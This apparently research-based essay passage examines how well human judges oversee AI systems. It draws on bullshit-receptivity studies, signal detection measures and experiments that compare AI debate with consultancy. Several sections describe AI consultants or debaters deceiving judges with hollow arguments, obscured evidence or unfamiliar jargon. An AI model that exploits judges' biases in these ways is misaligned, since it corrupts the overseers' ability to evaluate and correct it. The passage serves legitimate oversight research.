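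A simple difference between the two percentages would also put C first in this example, but it is less dependable when thresholds are extreme. Two people with a d′ of 1 are equally good at telling the statements apart, but if one has a c of 0 and the other a c of 1.5, the difference between hits and false alarms is 38 percentage points for the first and 14 for the second. The formula for d′ fails when either percentage is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of statements accepted and 1 to the number shown, for each type of statement. Someone who rejects all 40 statements then gets a d′ of 0 and a c of 1.98.

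Twenty statements of each kind are too few to be sure that C tells them apart better than B does. The standard error of each candidate's d′ is about 0.45, and C's lead over B is only 1.4 times its own standard error, so luck could explain it. With 40 of each kind and the same percentages, the lead would be about twice its standard error. The gap in c between A and B is already nearly five times its standard error with 20 of each kind. A test therefore needs fewer statements to identify a lenient or harsh judge than to identify a good one.

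The same model applies to ratings. A randomly chosen meaningful statement makes a stronger impression than a randomly chosen empty one 88% of the time if d′ is 1.68, and about 70% of the time if d′ is 0.76. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study scored about 60% on this measure with the models' ordinary explanations, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.36.

How much a judge's c matters depends on the kind of verdict. General leniency cancels out in the comparisons used for RLHF, because a rater who is generous to both answers still has to prefer one. It matters when a judge has to accept or reject a single answer, as in a consultancy or a decision to release a model. Candidate A would then approve most of the empty material. If the judges give ratings, a developer can correct for leniency by requiring a higher rating from A than from B, but this would not give either of them C's ability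 to tell the statements apart.

### Charitable readers

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected to treating a high rating for an empty statement as a mistake, as these measures do, because readers may find real insight in a sentence even if a computer wrote it. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade, and she replied, "Wow – that's interesting, who said that?" He explained that in Buddhism, phenomena are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He compared such sentences to Zen koans, which also seem to be nonsense but reward long reflection. However, he found no such insight in a sentence about access to "the quantum soup itself".

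Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, answered that their definition depends on how somebody produces a text, not how others interpret it. They had expected people to find meaning in the random sentences, and wanted to know who would. They added that people had rated the human quotations as more profound on average, so the random sentences were not equally good material for reflection.

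They then tested the objection that high ratings came from thoughtful readers who worked out a meaning. If that were true, people who reason well should give higher ratings, at least to the sentences that are easiest to interpret. Instead, people who scored higher on a reasoning test tended to give lower ratings. The correlation between test scores and ratings was −0.36 for the five random sentences that people had found most profound and −0.23 for the five they had found least profound.

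This is good evidence that charitable interpretation does not explain the overall pattern, although some people, such as Dalton's friend, may still be reading charitably in the way he describes. The argument from definition is as hard for a judge to use as Frankfurt's account, because both depend on how a text was produced. Dalton's interpretation is coherent, but he and his friend supplied the Buddhist ideas themselves. The sentence also fails Brown's test of adding a "not", since a reader with the same background could also have found a lesson in "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena".

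Dalton is right that people can call a sentence profound without believing it, so a high rating may mean only that they enjoyed thinking about it. The physics scale is less open to this objection, because reflecting on the claim that a photon is stiff can't make it true. But participants had no way to say that they couldn't tell, and an oversight judge who admits this is more useful than one who guesses.

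Charitable reading is also a risk in itself when the author is an AI system in training. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective people may find a meaning in an empty sentence and realize that they supplied it themselves. A judge who doesn't realize this will mentally repair a broken argument and reward the system for the repaired version, so training reinforces the broken argument that the system actually wrote.

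### From sentences to arguments

None of the three scales contains an argument, so participants never have to decide whether one thing follows from another. There is some evidence, though, that receptivity carries over from one kind of language to another. Evans and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between receptivity to New Age statements and to altered physical laws, though they had expected no correlation or a negative one. When we use their figures to control for belief in the real laws, a correlation of about 0.5 remains, so response bias explains only part of the result. They also cite Čavojová and colleagues, who found a correlation of about 0.6 between receptivity to New Age statements and to empty claims about health, relationships, economics and politics.

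Even so, a correlation of 0.6 means that the two scores share only 36% of their variance, and many people therefore do well with one kind of language and badly with another. Littrell warned against using any such scale as "one size fits all". His example, in Kara-Yakoubian's article, is a business professional who laughs at "vibrational energies" and then falls for a "customer differentiated value proposition" at work the next day. PostQuantum reports that the corporate scale predicted decisions in workplace scenarios better than the New Age scale did. If that pattern holds more widely, a test for people who will judge AI arguments should consist of arguments, preferably on the kinds of subjects they will judge.

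The test should also pair every empty argument with a sound one in the same style. The original research on profundity lacked this control. Its motivational quotations used plain language and its empty statements used New Age vocabulary, so anyone who disliked the vocabulary would have appeared able to tell the two apart. Familiarity with Chopra had a similar effect in one study, where people who knew who he was rated the random sentences 2.3 on average and the others rated them 2.6. Pennycook and colleagues themselves called for control items that correspond more directly to the empty ones. The physics and corporate scales come closer, because their makers built nonsense out of real laws and the sentence structure of real quotations.

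One way to make a pair of arguments is to take a sound one and break a single step. In an invented example, doctors give a drug to 5,000 randomly chosen patients and a placebo to 5,000 others. Over five years, 4% of the patients on the drug have a heart attack, compared with 6% of those on the placebo, so the drug probably prevents heart attacks. In the hollow version, the doctors, the patients and the conclusion stay the same, but the figures describe a fall in the level of a blood protein, and nothing connects that protein to heart attacks. Both versions are equally long, confident and full of numbers, so a candidate can tell them apart only by checking whether the evidence bears on the conclusion.

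Each candidate in such a test should see only one version of a pair, since seeing both would reveal the altered step. Specialists who don't know which version is which should agree on the correct verdict for each item before anyone uses it. Some of the hollow arguments should have true conclusions, and candidates should say whether the argument supports its conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. Otherwise they could do well by knowing the facts and ignoring the reasoning. They should also be able to answer that they can't tell.

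If the sound and hollow versions of each argument are written in both plain and technical wording, the test can also show whether style changes a candidate's threshold. Suppose a candidate accepts 70% of the sound arguments and 30% of the hollow ones in plain wording, which gives a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. In technical wording, the same candidate accepts 90% of the sound arguments and 60% of the hollow ones. Their d′ is almost unchanged at 1.03, but c drops to −0.77, so technical wording makes them more willing to accept both kinds of argument. Unlike general leniency, this bias does not cancel out when the judge compares two answers, because a system can use technical wording in only one of them. Under the signal detection model, this candidate would prefer a sound argument to a hollow one 77% of the time when both are in plain wording, but 58% of the time when only the hollow one is in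 technical wording.

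## Predicting who will be fooled

Testing every candidate on matched pairs of arguments takes time and help from specialists. It would be easier to choose judges by traits that employers already measure, such as intelligence, careful reasoning or education. Several of these traits weakly predict receptivity to empty text, but part of the connection comes from a general reluctance to give high ratings. Expert knowledge seems to protect people better, but only when it covers whatever makes the argument impressive.

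### Reasoning and vocabulary tests

Analytic thinking is the habit of checking a first impression. Psychologists usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Pennycook and Rand, in *Who falls for fake news?*, mention a sample in which 65% of people said 10 cents.

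Pennycook and colleagues gave participants problems like this along with several other tests. In the vocabulary test, people picked the word closest in meaning to a given word, such as "secluded" for "cloistered". A more varied set of reasoning problems covered common mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The table shows how test scores correlated with how profound people found empty statements, which in the second and third studies included Chopra's real tweets. A negative number means that people with higher scores tended to find the statements less profound.

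| Trait | Study 1 (279 students) | Study 2 (187 online workers) | Study 3 (114 online workers) | Study 4 (232 online workers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | −0.33 | – | – | – |
| Varied reasoning problems | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Vocabulary | −0.37 | −0.30 | – | – |
| Numeracy | −0.13 | −0.25 | – | – |
| Fluid intelligence (unfamiliar puzzles) | – | −0.27 | – | – |

Vocabulary predicted who would be fooled at least as well as most of the reasoning tests did. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people with a precise sense of what words mean are more likely to notice when the words in a sentence don't fit together. Numeracy was the weakest predictor in the first study, but that test had only three questions and low reliability (an alpha of 0.47). A nine-question version in the second study was more reliable and had a correlation of −0.25.

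Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' alphas estimates the correlation that perfectly reliable tests would show. In the first study, this changes the correlation for numeracy from −0.13 to −0.21 and the one for vocabulary from −0.37 to −0.51. The corrected figures help explain why people are receptive, but someone choosing a pool of judges has to use the tests that exist.

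Later research points the same way. In *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), 672 people rated meaningless statements written by an AI. Those with higher IQs tended to find the statements less profound, with a correlation of −0.28. *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, a meta-analysis by Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, pooled the results of 46 experiments. Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, reports that these experiments had more than 13,600 participants. Cognitive reflection had the strongest negative relationship with receptivity to bullshit, and vocabulary and arithmetic had somewhat weaker ones. The strength of these relationships varied between studies.

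People who rated empty statements highly also rated motivational quotations highly, as response bias would predict. This was one of the most robust results in the meta-analysis.

*Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022), a meta-analysis of 181 results, found a correlation of −0.19 between reflective thinking and belief in conspiracy theories. That is weaker than most of the figures in the table, although believing a conspiracy theory is different from being impressed by an empty sentence.

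Littrell found a similar pattern for corporate language. His second study measured open-minded thinking, willingness to engage with opposing views, cognitive reflection and fluid intelligence, among other things, according to QOSHE's *New Research* (2026). Chuniversiteit lists significant negative relationships between receptivity to this language and actively open-minded thinking, fluid intelligence and conflict detection (noticing that a tempting answer clashes with something else in the problem). About 26% of participants saw "a good amount" or "a great deal" of business savvy in the generated statements. Littrell said his results were the same in more and less educated samples, according to Munis's *Liking corporate BS may be a sign you're bad at decision-making* (2026).

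### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation of 0.3, which is typical of the table, means that the trait accounts for 9% of the variance in ratings (0.3 squared). The other 91% comes from everything else, including measurement error. It may help to imagine drawing two people at random and betting that the one with the higher reasoning score is the less receptive. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning the bet is

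P = ½ + arcsin(|r|)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. With no correlation, the chance is 50%. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 53%, 0.3 to 60% and 0.5 to 67%.

Suppose judges are selected by keeping only the top fifth of applicants on a reasoning test. Their average score is 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. If reasoning and receptivity have a correlation of −0.3, their average receptivity is about 0.42 standard deviations below the mean, or roughly a third of a point out of five on the New Age scale. About a third of them would still be more receptive than the average applicant.

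Adding a second test improves prediction only a little, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, cognitive reflection and vocabulary correlated at 0.41. Together they account for about 18% of the variance in receptivity, compared with 14% for vocabulary alone. A bet based on both scores would win about 64% of the time.

These figures come from students and online workers, whose reasoning ability probably varies more than that of the doctors and lawyers AI companies now recruit, who have already passed many exams. A test predicts less among people with similar scores. If professionals' scores vary half as much as those in the general sample, a correlation of 0.3 drops to about 0.16. Reasoning tests would then be least useful for the judges on whom companies spend the most.

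### Good judgment or low ratings

People who do well on reasoning tests may be better at telling empty statements from meaningful ones, or they may just be harder to impress. Pennycook and colleagues checked this by comparing participants' scores on reasoning problems with how well they told the two kinds of statement apart. The correlation was 0.23 in the third study, but in the fourth, which had twice as many participants, it was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance.

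In the third study, people one standard deviation above average on the reasoning problems tended to rate empty statements 0.30 points lower than average, and quotations only 0.08 points lower. In the fourth study, the differences were 0.17 points for empty statements and 0.09 for quotations. So about half of the apparent resistance to nonsense in the fourth study was a tendency to rate everything lower.

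The two results conflict less than they appear to. Allowing for chance, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.40 in the third study and between −0.03 and 0.23 in the fourth, so the ranges overlap. The average of the two correlations, weighted by sample size, is about 0.14, and at that level the bet on sensitivity would succeed 54% of the time. Leaving out people who knew of Chopra raises the correlations to 0.31 and 0.19, perhaps because some people recognized his style and didn't need to reason about it. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* describes the original results on sensitivity as less conclusive than those on receptivity.

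Research on news gives better evidence that analytic thinkers can tell good claims from bad ones. In an earlier study that Pennycook and Rand describe, people with higher cognitive reflection scores were better at telling real headlines from fabricated ones, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. In Pennycook and Rand's own three surveys, with 1,606 online workers, people who were more receptive to empty statements rated fabricated headlines as more accurate and were worse at telling them from real ones. Pennycook and Rand attribute this partly to "reflexive open-mindedness", a tendency to accept claims without thinking about them. Readers can check whether a headline is plausible, as they often can with an argument, but a random sentence gives them nothing to check.

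### Asking people how they think

The Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire about whether people like to think hard, hardly predicts receptivity to empty statements. It would therefore be a poor substitute for testing applicants to a pool of judges. Its items include "I prefer complex to simple problems". Among 543 people, Evans and colleagues found that scores correlated −0.04 with ratings of New Age statements and −0.05 with ratings of altered physical laws. Pennycook and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.13 in their second study. All three correlations could be due to chance.

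Pennycook and Rand's explanation is that unreflective people don't reflect enough to notice that they are unreflective. Another possible reason is that some people agree with almost anything on a questionnaire. Evans and colleagues found that this habit correlated at 0.30 with reported enjoyment of thinking and at 0.16 to 0.18 with the two kinds of receptivity. It therefore raised both sets of scores and could have hidden a negative relationship between them. But removing its influence only changes the correlations between enjoyment of thinking and each kind of receptivity to about −0.10.

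People's reports of how much they trust their intuition are more informative. Agreement with items such as "I believe in trusting my hunches" correlated at 0.39 with receptivity to New Age statements and at 0.25 with receptivity to altered physical laws. In *On the Disposition to Think Analytically*, Newton, Feeney and Pennycook argue that preference for intuition, preference for effortful thinking, actively open-minded thinking and close-minded thinking are separate traits, and they found that some of these predict certain outcomes better than others do. However, participants in these studies had no reason to hide their trust in hunches, whereas someone applying for a job as a judge would.

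### Other countries and age groups

Most of this research took place in the United States and Canada, but AI companies can recruit raters anywhere. *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs* compared about 200 Americans with about 200 Japanese participants. It found a correlation of −0.38 between cognitive reflection and receptivity among the Americans, but no association among the Japanese. The two groups had similar averages on both measures, so a difference in reasoning or receptivity doesn't explain this result. *Are Psychotic Experiences Related to Poorer Reflective Reasoning?* also found no negative relationship between reflection and receptivity in a sample of healthy young people. A company that validates a reasoning test on American applicants therefore can't assume the test will work elsewhere.

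Older people may make better judges than their reputation for falling for scams suggests. In *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty* (Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer, 2024), 213 people aged 24 to 78 rated empty and mundane statements. The older adults did better than the young and middle-aged ones, partly because they had larger vocabularies. In a second study, 92 people with an average age of 20 also rated the appeal of fraudulent investment pitches and of tactics that scammers use. People who were more receptive to the empty statements were more susceptible to the scams, with a correlation of 0.27. With so few participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.45. The result is still relevant because an investment pitch is closer to an argument than a New Age sentence is.

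### Religion and politics

Religious belief had a correlation of 0.27 with receptivity in each of the first two studies by Pennycook and colleagues. For belief in the paranormal, such as mind reading and astrology, the correlation was 0.35 in the second study and 0.30 in the fourth. For belief in conspiracy theories, it was 0.17. Only paranormal belief was also clearly related to sensitivity (−0.21); the correlation for conspiracy theories was −0.03. Some of this may come from the subject matter, since a person who already believes that minds can affect matter will more easily find meaning in a sentence about consciousness and space-time.

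The political correlations are of similar size or smaller. Across the three studies by Evans and colleagues, social conservatism correlated at 0.29 with receptivity to New Age statements and at 0.18 with receptivity to altered physical laws. For economic conservatism, the figures were 0.14 and 0.10. Sterling, Jost and Pennycook (2016), in *Are neoliberals more susceptible to bullshit?*, found that receptivity was modestly related to support for free markets and that moderates were more susceptible than people at either extreme. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio* linked receptivity to liking several Republican candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Evans and colleagues also cite a Swedish study in which social conservatism predicted receptivity even after the researchers controlled for thinking style.

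We can predict little about any individual from these results. Social conservatism accounts for about 8% of the variance in ratings of the New Age statements and 3% in ratings of the altered laws. Of two people drawn at random, the more conservative one is more receptive to the altered laws 56% of the time. Conservatism is even more weakly related to sensitivity to those laws (−0.13). The statements had no political content, and Evans and colleagues expect the pattern to depend on the topic, because liberals and conservatives both resist scientific findings that conflict with their views.

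### Trust in science and knowledge of it

Evans and colleagues found that people who valued science were barely better than others at telling real laws of physics from altered ones (a correlation of 0.07). These participants agreed with statements such as "Science provides us with a better understanding of the universe than does religion". They rated both the altered laws (0.12) and the real ones (0.15) as slightly more truthful than other people did, so they seem to have trusted anything that sounded like physics a little more.

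Basic knowledge of science did not help either. In the third study, 1,040 people took a quiz with seven true-or-false statements, such as "The center of the Earth is very hot". After controlling for receptivity to New Age statements, Evans and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz rated altered laws only 0.04 standard deviations lower, a difference that could be chance. But this quiz is a poor test of expertise, because someone can know that the center of the Earth is hot without knowing whether a photon can be stiff.

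Two experiments that Evans and colleagues cite compared people with more and less relevant training. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave short descriptions of psychological phenomena to adults without training, students in a neuroscience course, and neuroscience experts. Each description came with a good or a bad explanation, and some explanations also included neuroscience that was irrelevant to their logic.

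The untrained adults, the students and the experts all found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to the untrained adults and the students, but not to the experts. The effect was largest for bad explanations, so the non-experts became less sensitive to the difference between good and bad ones. Evans and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins that again found the effect among laypeople.

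In 2012, Eriksson tested more educated readers, 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They judged the quality of two published studies, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. Eriksson had given one of the abstracts an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract contained the equation. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show this effect.

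Expertise therefore protected people in both experiments when it covered the impressive part of the text. The neuroscientists could see that the neuroscience added nothing to the explanation, and people used to equations were not awed by the equation. Neither a postgraduate degree in another field nor a course in neuroscience was enough. In Eriksson's experiment, mathematical training seems to have helped even though the research was about anthropology and sociology.

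This matters for hiring professionals as judges. In the earlier example of the heart drug, a cardiologist should notice that nothing connects the blood protein to heart attacks. But if the argument rested on an elaborate but irrelevant statistical model, the cardiologist might be as impressed as anyone else. An AI system can draw on the vocabulary of every field, so training could lead it to use whichever vocabulary its judges don't know. Littrell thinks familiar language can be risky too. He told Kara-Yakoubian that almost anyone can fall for empty text that appeals to their own expertise, interests or biases.

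### The guru effect

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber used the term "guru effect" for the way people can admire writing because it is obscure. Readers normally think less of a text they can't follow. But if they trust the author, they may assume that the text means something and the fault is their own, and then conclude that an idea so hard to express must be especially deep. Pennycook and colleagues quote Sperber's remark that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

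A calculation with invented numbers shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose a reader thinks, from an author's reputation, that there is an 80% chance that a passage contains a real insight. The reader can't understand it. They believe that 90% of insightful passages on this subject would be too hard for them, but only 30% of empty ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the passage is insightful rises to

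(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%

The 30% figure is wrong, because anyone can write an empty passage that is impossible to follow. If 90% of empty passages were also too hard for the reader, the chance would stay at 80%, and failing to understand a passage would be no evidence of its quality.

Judges often have good reason to trust an AI system's knowledge. But training can make the system's empty arguments as hard to understand as its insightful ones, so judges shouldn't treat difficulty as evidence that an argument is good.

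The evidence for the guru effect is mostly indirect. Pennycook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought more highly of poems attributed to prestigious sources. Evans and colleagues mention another in which paintings with pseudo-profound titles seemed better than paintings with mundane ones. These experiments show that a name or title can add prestige, but not that obscurity increases readers' admiration for an author they already trust. Participants in the original profundity studies did not know who had written the statements, though they may have assumed that researchers would only show them meaningful ones.

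### Whether poor judges know that they are poor

Poor judges do less harm if they know when to say they can't tell. *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies by Čavojová, Šrol and Brezina that suggest many poor judges don't know this. They asked 596 and then 433 Slovak adults to classify statements as profound or not profound, and to estimate how well they and other people had done. Participants with low scores tended to overestimate their performance and to think they had beaten other people, while those with high scores tended to underestimate theirs. Littrell and Fugelsang reported the same pattern in *Bullshit blind spots*.

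A well-known statistical objection to this kind of finding is that it can appear even if everyone knows their own ability perfectly. Suppose true ability accounts for 75% of the variance in test scores and luck for the other 25%. The people in the bottom quarter score 1.27 standard deviations below the mean on average, and a quarter of that shortfall, 0.32 standard deviations, is bad luck. If everyone reports their true ability, the bottom quarter will seem to have overestimated themselves by 0.32 standard deviations, and the top quarter will seem to have underestimated themselves by the same amount. Scores and overestimation will have a correlation of −0.5.

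The pattern also appears if nobody has any idea how well they did. If everyone guesses 60%, those who scored 40% have overestimated and those who scored 80% have underestimated, but the good judges lack self-knowledge as much as the poor ones. To show that poor judges are especially bad at assessing themselves, researchers would need to find that poor judges' estimates follow their actual results less closely than other people's do. Researchers could also remove most of the effect of luck by using half of the statements to sort people into groups and the other half to measure overestimation.

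PsyPost's *Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success* (2023) describes a study that measured people's receptivity to bullshit and had them predict their own success on separate tasks. On verbal analogies and recall, highly receptive people did as well as everyone else, but they predicted their success less accurately and tended to overestimate it. Because their performance was no different, lucky or unlucky scores can't easily explain the gap in accuracy. However, the tasks did not involve judging arguments, and these people might recognize their limits better there.

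The Slovak studies also found that participants with higher self-esteem gave themselves higher scores but were no more accurate at classifying the statements. Participants with better verbal ability were more accurate, although verbal ability explained little of how people rated themselves. Someone recruiting a pool of judges would therefore learn more about applicants' self-esteem than their skill by asking how good they are at spotting empty arguments.

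## Choosing what the judge hears: one AI or two opposing ones

Personal traits predict only weakly who will be fooled, so someone choosing judges may gain more by changing what the judges hear. They can hear one AI system (consultancy) or two opposing ones (debate). Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. Judges have usually been about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But human judges' accuracy after a debate has ranged from 88%, when they had verified quotations, to about 58%, when they had only the arguments.

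### Debates about a hidden story

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates, and neither made people more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Later experiments allowed longer exchanges and hid the text from the judge, who could learn about it only from the debaters.

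In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people at New York University argued and judged questions about science fiction stories. Twelve were on the university's debate team and six were on the research team. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, one of them right. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. One round revealed less than 2% of a typical story. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

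Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts on debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, sometimes immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could correct their latest reasoning. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. The researchers expected debate's advantage to grow as AI systems improve, because more skilled debaters should miss less and more skilled consultants should be better at obscuring evidence.

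But when GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate did no better than consultancy. The researchers thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear. The human results also come from unusual judges. Most had experience in competitive debate, and they learned the right answer after every session. The team introduced consultancy several months after it began collecting debates, so the comparison was not fully controlled.

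*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the same 10-point advantage with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts well. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, and people in earlier research who could read the whole story scored 89%, only one point more than the judges scored after debates.

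Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were, using AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, while more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. If people respond the same way, training a system to win verdicts would make its judges more accurate in a debate and less accurate in a consultancy. That would be a stronger reason to prefer debate than the 10 points.

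### What a verified quotation does for the judge

Judges in these experiments did not have to trust the debaters to quote the story accurately. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. Suppose one debater quotes a captain saying "I never want to see Earth again" to show that she hates her home planet, and the other quotes the next line, in which she laughs and books a ticket home. The judge knows that both lines are in the story and needs only ordinary reading skill to decide what they mean together. The dishonest debater has to find an interpretation that fits every line the opponent might quote.

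A story contains everything that bears on the answer, and both debaters have read all of it. Many real tasks have no equivalent text. A verified quotation from a medical paper shows what the paper says but not whether the trial was sound. No passage can prove that a statistical model suits the data, or that a safety assessment has left nothing out. If two AI systems disagree about such things, the judge has to decide which one to believe without a neutral record to consult.

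Stories are also convenient because judges rarely have an opinion about them beforehand. In 91% of the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The experiments therefore show that debate can inform people who know nothing about a question, but not that it can correct people who believe something false, which is the harder task for most oversight judges.

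### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a subject on which people did have opinions. Its judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, selected from 650 candidates. Each judged several claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of discussion with one or two copies of GPT-4o. The judges could ask questions, and the AI systems had reference sources to cite. Scientific papers had settled whether each claim was true.

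Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues also report how judges reacted to right and wrong consultants, so we can use two measures from signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), to see what went wrong in the consultancies.

| | Judge favored the consultant's answer when it was right | Judge favored it when it was wrong | d′ | c |
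|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the consultancy | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After the consultancy | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

Listening to a consultant hardly improved people's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It mainly made them more willing to accept whatever the consultant said. Debate did improve that ability. If we assume judges had no general preference for calling claims true or false, their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, rose from 0.67 to 1.05.

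Judges' stated probabilities were also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where they would have done better to say 50% every time.

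According to the paper, debate's lead over consultancy was much larger for judges with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points). Both groups gained about 7 points from debates. The difference came from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised skeptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. A test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive (p = 0.13), and debate's 4.7-point lead among skeptics could be chance. But mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

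The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead was 10 points for COVID-19, so it must have been smaller for climate change.

### Judges who expect the system to be right

A consultant that is wrong half of the time is a useful stress test, but people who judge real systems expect them to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this expectation in *Confirmation bias*. They accurately told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it answered three out of four questions correctly.

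In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one each about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they wanted, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have matched the model's 75% by always agreeing with it. A judge who accepts everything is useless for oversight, so their accuracy when the model was wrong matters more. The model's initial answer was wrong 192 times, and people answered correctly in 72 of those cases (38%). Rahman and colleagues' judges did almost as well against wrong consultants (37%), although nobody had told those judges to expect a reliable consultant.

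Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a debate with one turn. This made them more cautious. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned test found no clear benefit. When a model is usually right, extra skepticism can help judges catch its rare errors without raising their average accuracy much. Anyone who builds a pool of judges and looks only at average accuracy could therefore miss the benefit that matters for oversight.

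In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time. Over several weeks, each read GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Afterward they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This was also true of people who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people trusted a whole answer because they found a fact that supported part of it.

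Some of this increase may have been reasonable, since readers have some grounds for trusting an answer more if most of its claims prove true and its source is usually right. But the checking was supposed to expose the wrong answers, and it mostly failed to. Participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, while ten other people who researched the questions without an AI answer scored 73%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but two of them outscored all 106 participants who had the AI's answer. It seems wise to have judges record their own view before they see the system's answer and, in a debate, not to tell them which side the system actually favors.

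### Strong debaters and nothing to check

Carro and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests, using Claude Opus 4.5 as consultant and debater. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true. They recruited native English speakers online, told them not to consult other sources, and kept 507 responses across five conditions, including group discussions. The study also tested AI judges, which did not benefit consistently.

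Each person judged one pair of statements. They chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, each side wrote three turns of up to 100 words. There was no hidden story, and the judge had no verified quotations and could not question the debaters. This setup is closer to a person reading an AI system's argument about an unfamiliar subject.

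Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did in the debate condition (58 to 68).

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%, so these people may have done little better than guessing.

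### How the study balanced beliefs

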